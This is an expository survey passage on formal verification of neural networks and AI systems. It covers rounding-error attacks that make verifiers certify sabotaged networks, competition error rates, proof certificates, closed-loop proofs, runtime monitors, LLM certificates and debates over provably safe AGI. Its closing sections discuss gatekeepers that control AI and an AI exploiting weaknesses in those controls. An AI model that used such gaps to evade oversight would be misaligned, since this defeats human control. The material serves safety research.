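A correct proof about a network f may not hold for the product that contains f. The product computes f with rounded numbers, and it may act on thousands of outputs in a row when the proof covers only one. The proof itself may also be wrong if the verifier has a bug.

### A network that exploits rounding

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits and round off the rest. The number 16,777,217 (2²⁴ + 1) needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it down to 16,777,216.

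Most verifiers reason as if there were no rounding. To see how someone could exploit this, add four neurons to the example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂):

u = ReLU(1)
v = ReLU(u + 16,777,216)
w = ReLU(v − 16,777,216)
d = ReLU(1 − w)

Let the new output be y + 2d. In exact arithmetic, v is 16,777,217, so w is 1 and d is 0. The new network computes the same function as the old one, and claim B (the output is at most 2.5) still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, v is 16,777,216, so w is 0 and d is 1, and the network returns 4 at (1, 0), which violates claim B. A verifier that calculates with 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, gets d = 0, as in exact arithmetic, and reports claim B as proved.

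*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacks CROWN, an incomplete verifier, in a similar way. Both attacks require control over the weights, which is realistic if, for example, a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept networks from outsiders.

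### Wrong verdicts on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard also got wrong verdicts on networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained classifiers of digits and small colour photographs in the usual way for robustness, and checked them with MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Their attack works like this:

1. Take a picture that MIPVerify reports as robust and darken it gradually. Stop where the verdict is about to change, so that a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would make it "not robust".
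2. Use the verifier itself to find the picture in the ball that comes closest to a different class.
3. Change small patches of that picture at random by up to 0.0000002, staying inside the ball, until the running network gives the wrong class.

The third step works because rounding errors accumulate over many additions, so tiny changes to the input make the output fluctuate irregularly even when no ReLU changes state. These fluctuations depend on the software, so Jia and Rinard ran a separate search for each of several standard implementations of a convolutional layer on CPUs and GPUs.

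The darkened pictures are robust by the narrowest possible margin, so a user would rarely come across one by chance. A verifier could block this attack by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error, but it would need a guaranteed limit on that error. The error in the sabotaged example network is 2, and the network's maker could increase it by changing one weight. Jia and Rinard conclude that ad hoc patches cannot solve the problem, and recommend that verifiers model the arithmetic accurately or conservatively, or that developers use quantised networks, whose whole-number arithmetic avoids these errors.

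Some verifiers, such as DeepPoly, allow for rounding. But Jia and Rinard note that this covers programs that multiply and add in the direct way, and that nobody had studied how well it extends to faster methods that rearrange the calculation. According to *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), Szász and colleagues made the broader point in 2025 that a method can be sound for the real-valued network but not for the network as deployed.

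The order in which a processor adds numbers can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 is 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) is 1. Two processors that add in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs from the same network file, and a saboteur could build a switch into the network that turns on in only one of them. A proof about the deployed system has to cover the order its hardware and software use, or every order they might use.

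### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools can follow every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 short C programs with known answers.

One program computes SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), a smooth function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Increasing x never decreases the result in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, the result is 0.9375 when x = 15, but drops to about 0.9374999 when x is increased by 0.000003.

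Each tool had 15 minutes per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent. The next table gives the averages by type of program.

| Program | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% | 14% |
| Networks whose output can change only slowly | 9.8% | 0% |
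| Networks that encode logical formulas | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks (a type with feedback) | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers from VNN-COMP | 3% | 0% |
| Probability estimators from VNN-COMP | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows contain the most realistic networks, although these have only 64 to 512 neurons. CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the controller programs, 80 out of 296. It had the most correct verdicts overall, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. Many of the errors arose because CBMC had no code for functions such as tanh and allowed them to return almost any value. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, the wrong verdicts fell to 25 and the correct ones to 354. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 162 programs.

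Verifiers that ignore rounding can handle networks with a million neurons, while tools that model it exactly often fail on networks with a few dozen. Even source code doesn't fully determine a program's results, because the 1999 C standard lets the accuracy of floating-point arithmetic vary between systems.

### Mistakes by verifiers

VNN-COMP 2026 gives some idea of how often specialised verifiers are wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted the main-track verdicts that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had 1 and settled 3,164 queries correctly. NeuralSAT had 94, about 3 per cent of its verdicts, and nnenum had 58. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

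Agate, an early-stage tool by a single developer, had 955 incorrect results. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples, which made them invalid. Invalid counterexamples matter less than false proofs because they are much easier to detect, but the published totals count both together.

Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the query by a small tolerance. This changed the question, because a property may hold exactly but fail once the input region is slightly larger, so two tools with opposite answers could both be right. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any tool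 that had reported a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not be used to refute other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a counterexample very close to the limit may still pass on one computer and fail on another.

No such check exists for proofs. The organisers notice a false proof only when another tool finds a real counterexample, so the totals are a lower limit on the number of false proofs. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as proved after a search that may miss violations, yet only two of its verdicts were marked wrong. Its search may be very good, or some of its 204 accepted proofs may be false with counterexamples that no one has found.

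Benchmarks with known answers help developers find bugs in verifiers. For the 2026 competition, the α,β-CROWN team supplied a version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples that attacks are likely to miss. The 3-SAT benchmark also has known answers, because its proposer generated formulas he knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions may score tools directly against known answers. Developers can also look for bugs without known answers. ACT compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network, and a run outside the bounds means the verifier has made a mistake. But passing such tests shows only that a verifier was right on those queries, just as testing a network covers only the inputs tried.

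### Proof certificates

A verifier could instead justify each proof separately. A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a small independent program can check, so that users have to trust only the checker. For claim B, y ≤ 2.5, the certificate could look like this:

| Case | Formula or bound for y | Inequalities to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
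| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover the whole square, that each formula follows from the network, and that the sums are right. It does not have to search for anything. The multipliers in the third column always exist when linear reasoning can prove a case. By Farkas' lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1.

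The size of a certificate grows with the number of cases. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits to prove the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, and every split adds a case. A certificate that stored one eight-byte number for each of a network's 300 neurons in every case would take up about 3.6 gigabytes, while the 41 networks together take up less than three megabytes. Modern verifiers close cases sooner, which makes the certificate smaller.

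Checking a proof takes much less work than finding it. Each case needs roughly one pass through the weights, which is about 13,000 multiplications for an ACAS Xu network, or 20 billion for all the cases. An ordinary processor can do that in well under an hour. But the checker should use exact fractions, which are far slower, to avoid the verifier's rounding problem. It also has to check how the verifier derived the bounds on each neuron. Complexity theory suggests that some true properties have no short certificate in any format.

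VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal, now that research on producing them is growing.

### What TorchLean formalises

A certificate can be valid but cover a different network from the one in use. Developers usually write a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, while the product may run yet another version. George and colleagues list mistakes that can change the network along the way, such as using a different rule for padding the edges of an image.

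The TorchLean system defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean, whose small core checks every step of a proof. TorchLean translates the network into a graph of basic operations with an exact mathematical meaning. Running the network, training it and computing bounds all use this same graph. TorchLean can interpret the numbers in the graph in several ways, including as exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers and intervals. Each array's type includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions.

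TorchLean contains interval bounds and CROWN-style linear bounds, and it can check certificates from outside verifiers against the graph. George and colleagues also proved that its method for computing gradients is correct for the operations it supports. Two of them, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, lead the α,β-CROWN team, so they work on both the fast search and the independent check.

TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but George and colleagues treat the code for this as an external interface that Lean has not verified, so anyone who runs a network this way has to trust that code. The tests included parts of VNN-COMP-style benchmarks, which is much less than certifying a whole competition's results.

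### From one decision to many

Even a valid proof about the running code may cover only one output at a time. Suppose a network advises a pilot once a second while another aircraft approaches at the same altitude. A verifier has proved that the network always advises either "climb" or "descend" in this situation, and either would avoid a collision if the pilot kept to it. If the network alternates between them, the aircraft stays roughly level and the two collide, even though each piece of advice satisfied the property.

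To rule this out, a proof has to include the aircraft. Let x_t be the state of the system at step t, such as positions and speeds, and let g describe how the state changes when the network's output f(x_t) takes effect:

x_{t+1} = g(x_t, f(x_t))

The closed-loop property is that the system stays in a safe set S for T steps from every starting state in X₀:

for all x₀ in X₀ and all t ≤ T: x_t is in S

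Tools for closed-loop reachability over-approximate the states the system can reach. They start with the set of initial states X₀, bound the network's outputs on it, compute a set containing every state those outputs could lead to, and check that every state in this new set is safe. They then use the new set as the starting set for the next step.

Approximation errors can build up quickly over repeated steps. For example, a ReLU network can exactly compute the controller f(x) = ½x. In the system x_{t+1} = x_t − f(x_t), each step halves x, so a start between −1 and 1 ends within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Box bounds give f(x) a range of −½ to ½ but don't record how it depends on x, so they put the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the box reaches from about −58 to 58. Better tools track how each value depends on the starting state and split the starting set into smaller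 parts.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks as part of a closed loop, working backwards from collisions. They found encounters in which the aircraft collide even with perfect sensors, pilots who follow the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. The open-loop proofs for these networks remain valid, but they do not imply that the networks prevent collisions.

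### The closed-loop competition of 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of closed-loop tools. The 2026 comparison included four tools and 12 benchmarks. The next table shows results for three of the tools on some of the systems.

| System and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front brakes | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
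| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
| Drone settles at a given height | proved in 33 s | proved in 58 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 14 min |
| Aeroplane stays within limits for 2 s | violated | violated | violated |
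| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Training affects how hard they are to verify, as it does for classifiers. CROWN-Reach split the robot's starting positions into 640 parts for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robust one. Simulations suggest that the spacecraft controller is safe, but CORA's over-approximation grows too large to prove it. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, and the four returning tools settled almost the same queries.

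Results can depend on details outside the network. Three of the tools proved that the controller of a single pendulum meets its requirement when it reacts at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the controller fails the requirement.

The VerticalCAS benchmark is similar to ACAS Xu. It has nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons, and once a second it advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is sinking towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. To be safe, the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the next ten seconds. If the pilot responds with medium acceleration, the tools proved the two slower descents safe and found violations in the two faster ones. If the pilot always responds in the worst permitted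 way, only the slowest descent is safe.

No advice could have prevented most of these violations. The strongest climb the benchmark permits accelerates the aircraft upward at a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second still sinks 35.5 feet in the first two seconds of that climb, so even if it starts 133 feet above the intruder, it ends up less than 100 feet above it. The same happens from 129 feet at 25.5 feet per second. Better advice could have prevented the violation at 22.5 feet per second, since an immediate strong climb would have kept the aircraft at least 105 feet above the intruder.

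The requirement also covers only altitude. The aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, so after ten seconds they still have 15 left to correct the problem. Each proof is also limited to one fixed way of responding, while a pilot with three choices in each of ten seconds has 59,049 possible sequences.

### Proofs without a time limit

Instead of following the system step by step, one can look for a set of states that it never leaves. Suppose a set I contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and

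for all x in I: g(x, f(x)) is in I

Then the system stays in I after one step, and so after every later step. The condition involves only one step, so an ordinary verifier can check it if g is written as part of the network. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve does this for nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. A second network is trained to describe the set I.

Finding I is the difficult part. Fink, Adiego and colleagues review these methods in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* and write that constructing valid sets for large non-linear networks is still a research problem. The proof also depends on g. In VNN-COMP's drone benchmark, g is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proof is about this imitation, so it may not apply if a gust of wind or a worn motor makes the real drone behave differently.

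### A monitor that overrides the network

The network can be left unverified if something simpler stands between it and the machine. This arrangement, known as runtime assurance, needs a set I of safe states and a simple backup controller b with

for all x in I: g(x, b(x)) is in I

At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the set I, the monitor lets the action through, and otherwise it uses the fallback b. The system therefore stays in I whatever the network does. Since the network f does not appear in the condition, its size, training and rounding errors do not affect the proof.

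For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, b can be braking, and I contains the states from which braking still prevents a crash. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres. Suppose the obstacle is 78 metres away and the network's output is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The car would travel 3 metres and then need another 76 to stop, for a total of 79, so the monitor rejects this output and brakes.

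Such a monitor is much easier to verify than a large network, but it needs the distance to the obstacle. If the distance comes from a camera and a network that fails to detect the obstacle, the monitor will let the car hit it. For some obstacles, a radar can measure the distance directly without relying on the network, but no comparable instrument recognises stop signs. The system also needs a safe fallback at all times. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A cautious monitor may also intervene so often that the network adds little.

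A monitor can itself be a verified network. The proposal for the safeNLP benchmark suggests using small verified text classifiers to filter what reaches a larger language system. The guarantee covers only the regions of text for which a verifier has proved the classifier correct.

### What safety standards ask for

Industrial plants already separate control from protection. Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, dedicated systems bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues report that the standard does not currently consider neural networks for protection. An engineer could still use a network for ordinary control and leave protection to conventional equipment, an arrangement similar to the monitor described above.

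Some newer documents do address machine learning. According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, the ISO/IEC 24029 series and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Because these are only recommendations, developers can still argue for safety in other ways.

The guidelines also divide the work of writing a property. A safety engineer starts from a risk analysis and states, for instance, that a temperature must never exceed 60 °C. A control engineer turns this into limits on the quantities the system measures, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits as a formula that a verifier accepts. Fink and colleagues say the three often misunderstand one another and have to repeat the process several times. They would like tools that safety and control engineers can use directly.

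EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on formal methods for machine learning, in April 2023. Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with three networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Collins writes in its description of these networks, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval. Collins calls checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions.

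The properties Collins chose are modest by comparison. The robustness queries change 2 to 16 of a network's several hundred inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. Other queries require local monotonicity, or a predicted lifetime within a given range. These predictions are used mainly to schedule maintenance, where people have more time to notice a wrong answer than they would in flight control.

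## Proofs about language models and whole AI systems

Large language models are far bigger than the networks that verifiers handle well, and nobody has a formal definition of a good answer to an arbitrary question. Some researchers look for narrower properties that they can prove. Others leave the model unverified and try to prove that the system around it will prevent harm.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

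A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In a transformer, attention lets each token collect information from the others. An attention head gives every token j a score, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and returns a weighted average. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, it computes

s_j = q · k_j,  p_j = exp(s_j) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ),  output = Σⱼ p_j v_j

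where the head computes the lists q, k_j and v_j from the tokens.

In an ordinary layer, every multiplication involves a fixed weight, so zonotopes and linear bounds handle it exactly. In attention, both factors depend on the input. Take a single product qk, where q is at least l_q and k is at least l_k. Since (q − l_q)(k − l_k) can't be negative,

qk ≥ l_q k + l_k q − l_q l_k

This is a sound linear bound, and its error is exactly (q − l_q)(k − l_k). If q and k each vary over a range of width 1, the error can reach 1. If both ranges double, it can reach 4, whereas the largest error in the linear bounds on a ReLU would only double. Each score in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, adds up 64 such products, and the model repeats the process in 12 layers.

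Softmax causes further trouble. Suppose there are two tokens, with scores anywhere between −1 and 1. Each exponential is then between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum is between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing one box by the other puts the weight p₁ between 0.07 and 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the formula removes this error:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

Boxes now give the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88, but they still don't record that p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 1, the output is always 1, while the separate ranges allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. Some verifiers for transformers therefore add the sum as a constraint.

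Most transformers also divide each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which depends on the input too. The small vision transformers in VNN-COMP leave this step out.

### From small classifiers to GPT-2

Researchers have nevertheless used zonotopes to produce proofs for small text classifiers. Some of these proofs cover attacks that replace any word in a long sentence with a synonym. Trying every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

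*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar method to two complete pretrained models. BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters and two layers, judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive. GPT-2, in the version with 124 million parameters, predicts the next token. The property is that its prediction t* stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly:

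for all x within ε of x₀: f_{t*}(x) > f_t(x) for every other token t

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this means 50,256 comparisons. The method relies on the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input number. Computing the Jacobian for the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the method builds a zonotope for a limited number of outputs. Because these outputs share variables, common terms cancel when the method compares two of them.

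The validity of the resulting certificates depends on a safety factor that widens the bounds, so they are not strict proofs. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent of 50 texts for GPT-2 at ε = 0.002, but some certificates in the experiments were false. A factor of 2 eliminated the false certificates in all 450 tests and lowered the share certified to 40 per cent. However, those tests used only 150 different texts, each with three values of ε. Even if the factor had been fixed in advance, 150 texts without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

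*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to several open-weight language models, including GPT-2. CORA encloses the approximation error at every non-linear step in an interval, so its proofs need no separate factor to account for that error.

Working out what these properties mean for real text is a bigger problem than proving them. Casadio and colleagues found that few points in a verified region correspond to real sentences, and a region as small as ε = 0.002 may contain no text other than the original. Such a proof is mainly useful to interpretability researchers, who often explain a model's behaviour on a single input and want to know whether the explanation also holds for nearby inputs.

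*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) concludes that abstract interpretation and SMT solvers still work only for small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. But it notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical description of the changes that preserve a text's meaning, so even a much faster verifier would not have the right set of inputs to check.

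### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers normally don't use an explanation of why a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used one to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of K numbers. Because the task is exactly defined, they could prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

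With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof, but a long one. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can consider only the largest number, the last number (which determines q) and whichever other number would disturb the result most. If that other number can't change the answer, a mixture of less disruptive ones can't either. That leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations to check.

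Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and compared the bounds they gave. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This suggests that proofs are useful even when nobody needs the guarantee, because they measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for.

The main obstacle was noise in the trained network's weights, which follow a pattern only approximately. A proof has to assume that the deviations from this pattern combine in the worst way. For example, 64 deviations of size 0.01 could add up to 0.64, although with random signs their total would typically be about 0.08. The overestimate then grows with each further multiplication.

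Two later papers extended the method to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains a transformer's ReLU layer as estimating an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects. Its proof took about a third of the time needed to run the network on every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks.

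That task has only 14,400 inputs, so the saving has little practical value. It would matter for a language model, whose inputs nobody can enumerate, but no one has an explanation of a whole language model precise enough to use this way.

### Guarantees from samples

Sampling avoids the size of the model altogether. A statistical certificate for a language model usually takes three steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over prompts, for example by combining a request with randomly chosen wordings.
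2. Draw n prompts, run the model on each, and have a judge decide whether the answer is acceptable.
3. Compute limits on the probability p of an unacceptable answer, at a chosen level of confidence.

If all 300 sampled answers are acceptable, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts from this distribution. A model that failed on 1 per cent of them would give 300 acceptable answers only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

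Gagandeep Singh, one of the developers of DeepPoly, now works on formal guarantees for language models. In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that certificates for secure code generation and catastrophic conversational risks generalise better than standard evaluations. The abstract of a keynote at the PLDI conference, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), makes the same comparison with benchmarks and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a certificate applies, on average, across the whole distribution of prompts. A score on a fixed list of prompts gives no guarantee about other prompts, and red teaming finds failures without showing how common they are.

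But an average is a weak guarantee against an attacker, who can look for the prompts that fail. Unlike randomised smoothing, these certificates have no theorem that extends the guarantee to every input in a region. Even without attackers, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 bad answers in a million conversations. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about three million samples with no failures. The judge, which is often another language model, can also be wrong.

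Certificates of this kind can provide much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous. Singh's group represented conversations as random walks between related questions and bounded the probability that a model eventually gives a catastrophic answer. For the worst model, the certified lower bound was as high as 70 per cent. Such a model is unsafe in conversations of this type even without assuming a clever attacker.

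For a single prompt, a model checker can do better than sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. The model checker follows the likely branches and adds up the probabilities of the answers that have some property, such as containing a given word. But it leaves out the other branches, and their combined probability can grow with the length of the answer. If it keeps enough tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability at every step, it is guaranteed to cover only 60 per cent of the total probability after ten tokens and 0.6 per cent after a hundred.

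### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable, whatever its weights are. Several people behind the methods of neural network verification helped to write it, including Seshia, Szegedy and Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
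- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The specification can be a limit on risk. Let W be a set of world models that the designers consider possible, a an action and H a harmful outcome. The requirement might be

for all M in W: P_M(H | a) ≤ P_M(H | do nothing) + δ

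where P_M is the probability according to model M, and δ is the added risk that people are willing to accept. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a limit relative to doing nothing as one example of a specification. She is a co-author of the 2024 proposal and directs a British research programme based on it.

Using a set of models allows for uncertainty. Adding harsher conditions to the set W makes the proof more trustworthy but forces the car to drive more cautiously. The car in the earlier example needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second when its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared. Adding a wet road to W, where the brakes slow it by only 4, raises the distance to 112.5 metres. Adding ice, where they slow it by 1, raises the distance to 450 metres.

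In many versions of the proposal, the AI submits each action to a gatekeeper along with a proof that the action is safe, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. The AI can be large, opaque and untrustworthy, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever found it. The gatekeeper is similar to the monitor that overrides a car's network, but engineers have to work out in advance which states the monitor accepts, while a gatekeeper could accept any action the AI can prove safe, provided the world model and the specification cover it.

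### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will find and exploit any weakness in the systems that are supposed to control it.
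2. Testing can't show that there are no weaknesses, but a proof can.
3. So only provably safe systems can guarantee control.

They propose to prove properties of the systems an AI might use or run on, without proving everything about the AI itself. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Even a superintelligent AI can't do what is mathematically impossible. Omohundro considers hardware especially important because provable protections there would limit how much computing power an AI can use and control whether it can copy itself.

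The second premise is too strong. A proof shows that a mathematical model of the system has no weakness of the stated kind, while an attacker deals with the physical system. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can flip bits in a memory chip just by reading neighbouring rows very often. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored in it, so this attack could defeat a program even if its proof is correct. A proof that uses a better model of the chip can rule out this attack, but not attacks that rely on other effects the model omits.

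Omohundro has defended a more modest version, in which a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. On this view, proof is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This version is easier to defend, but it lacks the guarantee that made proof seem like the only path to safety. It also depends on the first premise, because an AI that had learned not to attack its controls might be safe behind imperfect ones, although nobody could prove it.

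### Is there an adequate model of the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI are not realistic in the near term. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs in the lander's software would not cause a failure. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the total failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

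Dickson also points out that self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash. Given the money and lives at stake, he takes the absence of such proofs as evidence that they are not practical. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Defenders of formal methods reply that engineers don't have an exact model of a bridge either, but they have design rules that keep bridges standing for a very long time. One could write these rules formally and prove that a design follows them. Anyone could check the proof, so the public would no longer have to rely on an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

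This seems right for bridges, and it shows that a rough model can support a useful guarantee. But the design rules rest on experience of how bridges fail, and no adversary directs the wind at cases the rules overlooked. Omohundro draws a similar distinction between random events that an adversary cannot influence, for which ordinary probability is enough, and events that only look random. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is about the second kind, where past experience is least reliable.

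### Can anyone write the specification?

Dickson also objects that the threats people fear most are too complex to specify and model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses of a synthesised DNA sequence stays below a limit. Doing this for an arbitrary sequence would require defining harm and predicting what the sequence does in a human body. Dickson compares this with a 2022 simulation at the University of Illinois, which covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

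Omohundro replies that nobody needs to predict the effects of arbitrary DNA. A biosafety board could draw up a list A of permitted sequences, and the proof would cover only the machine:

for every request r: if the machine synthesises r, then r is in A

This addresses the objection because the property concerns a machine that people design and requires no model of biology. The biological judgement moves to the board, which can leave out anything doubtful. A proof still wouldn't cover a buyer who joins several permitted sequences in a laboratory, unless the board had considered that too.

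A gatekeeper suits threats that have to pass through a particular machine, such as a synthesiser, a login or a chip, but it is much less helpful when the harm comes from what people believe. Dickson's other example is a chatbot whose answers someone might use for disinformation. The harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it, and even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. No board can list the permitted sentences without making the chatbot useless.

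Ammann treats the specification as an open social problem as well as a mathematical one. Her programme includes work on how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete.

### Is the starting information good enough?

Even a perfect world model needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson notes that Dalrymple and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. To show how hard collecting such data can be, he describes a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He doubts that anyone will soon have the data to simulate a whole person.

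Omohundro objects that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical model, and gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, its position x and speed v obey

m · dv/dt = −kx

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² then never changes, because its rate of change is v(m · dv/dt + kx), which is zero. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight stays within a distance √(2E/k) of its resting position. For a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and at most 1 joule of energy, this distance is at most 10 centimetres. The proof holds for all future times and doesn't depend on knowing the weight's exact position or speed at the start.

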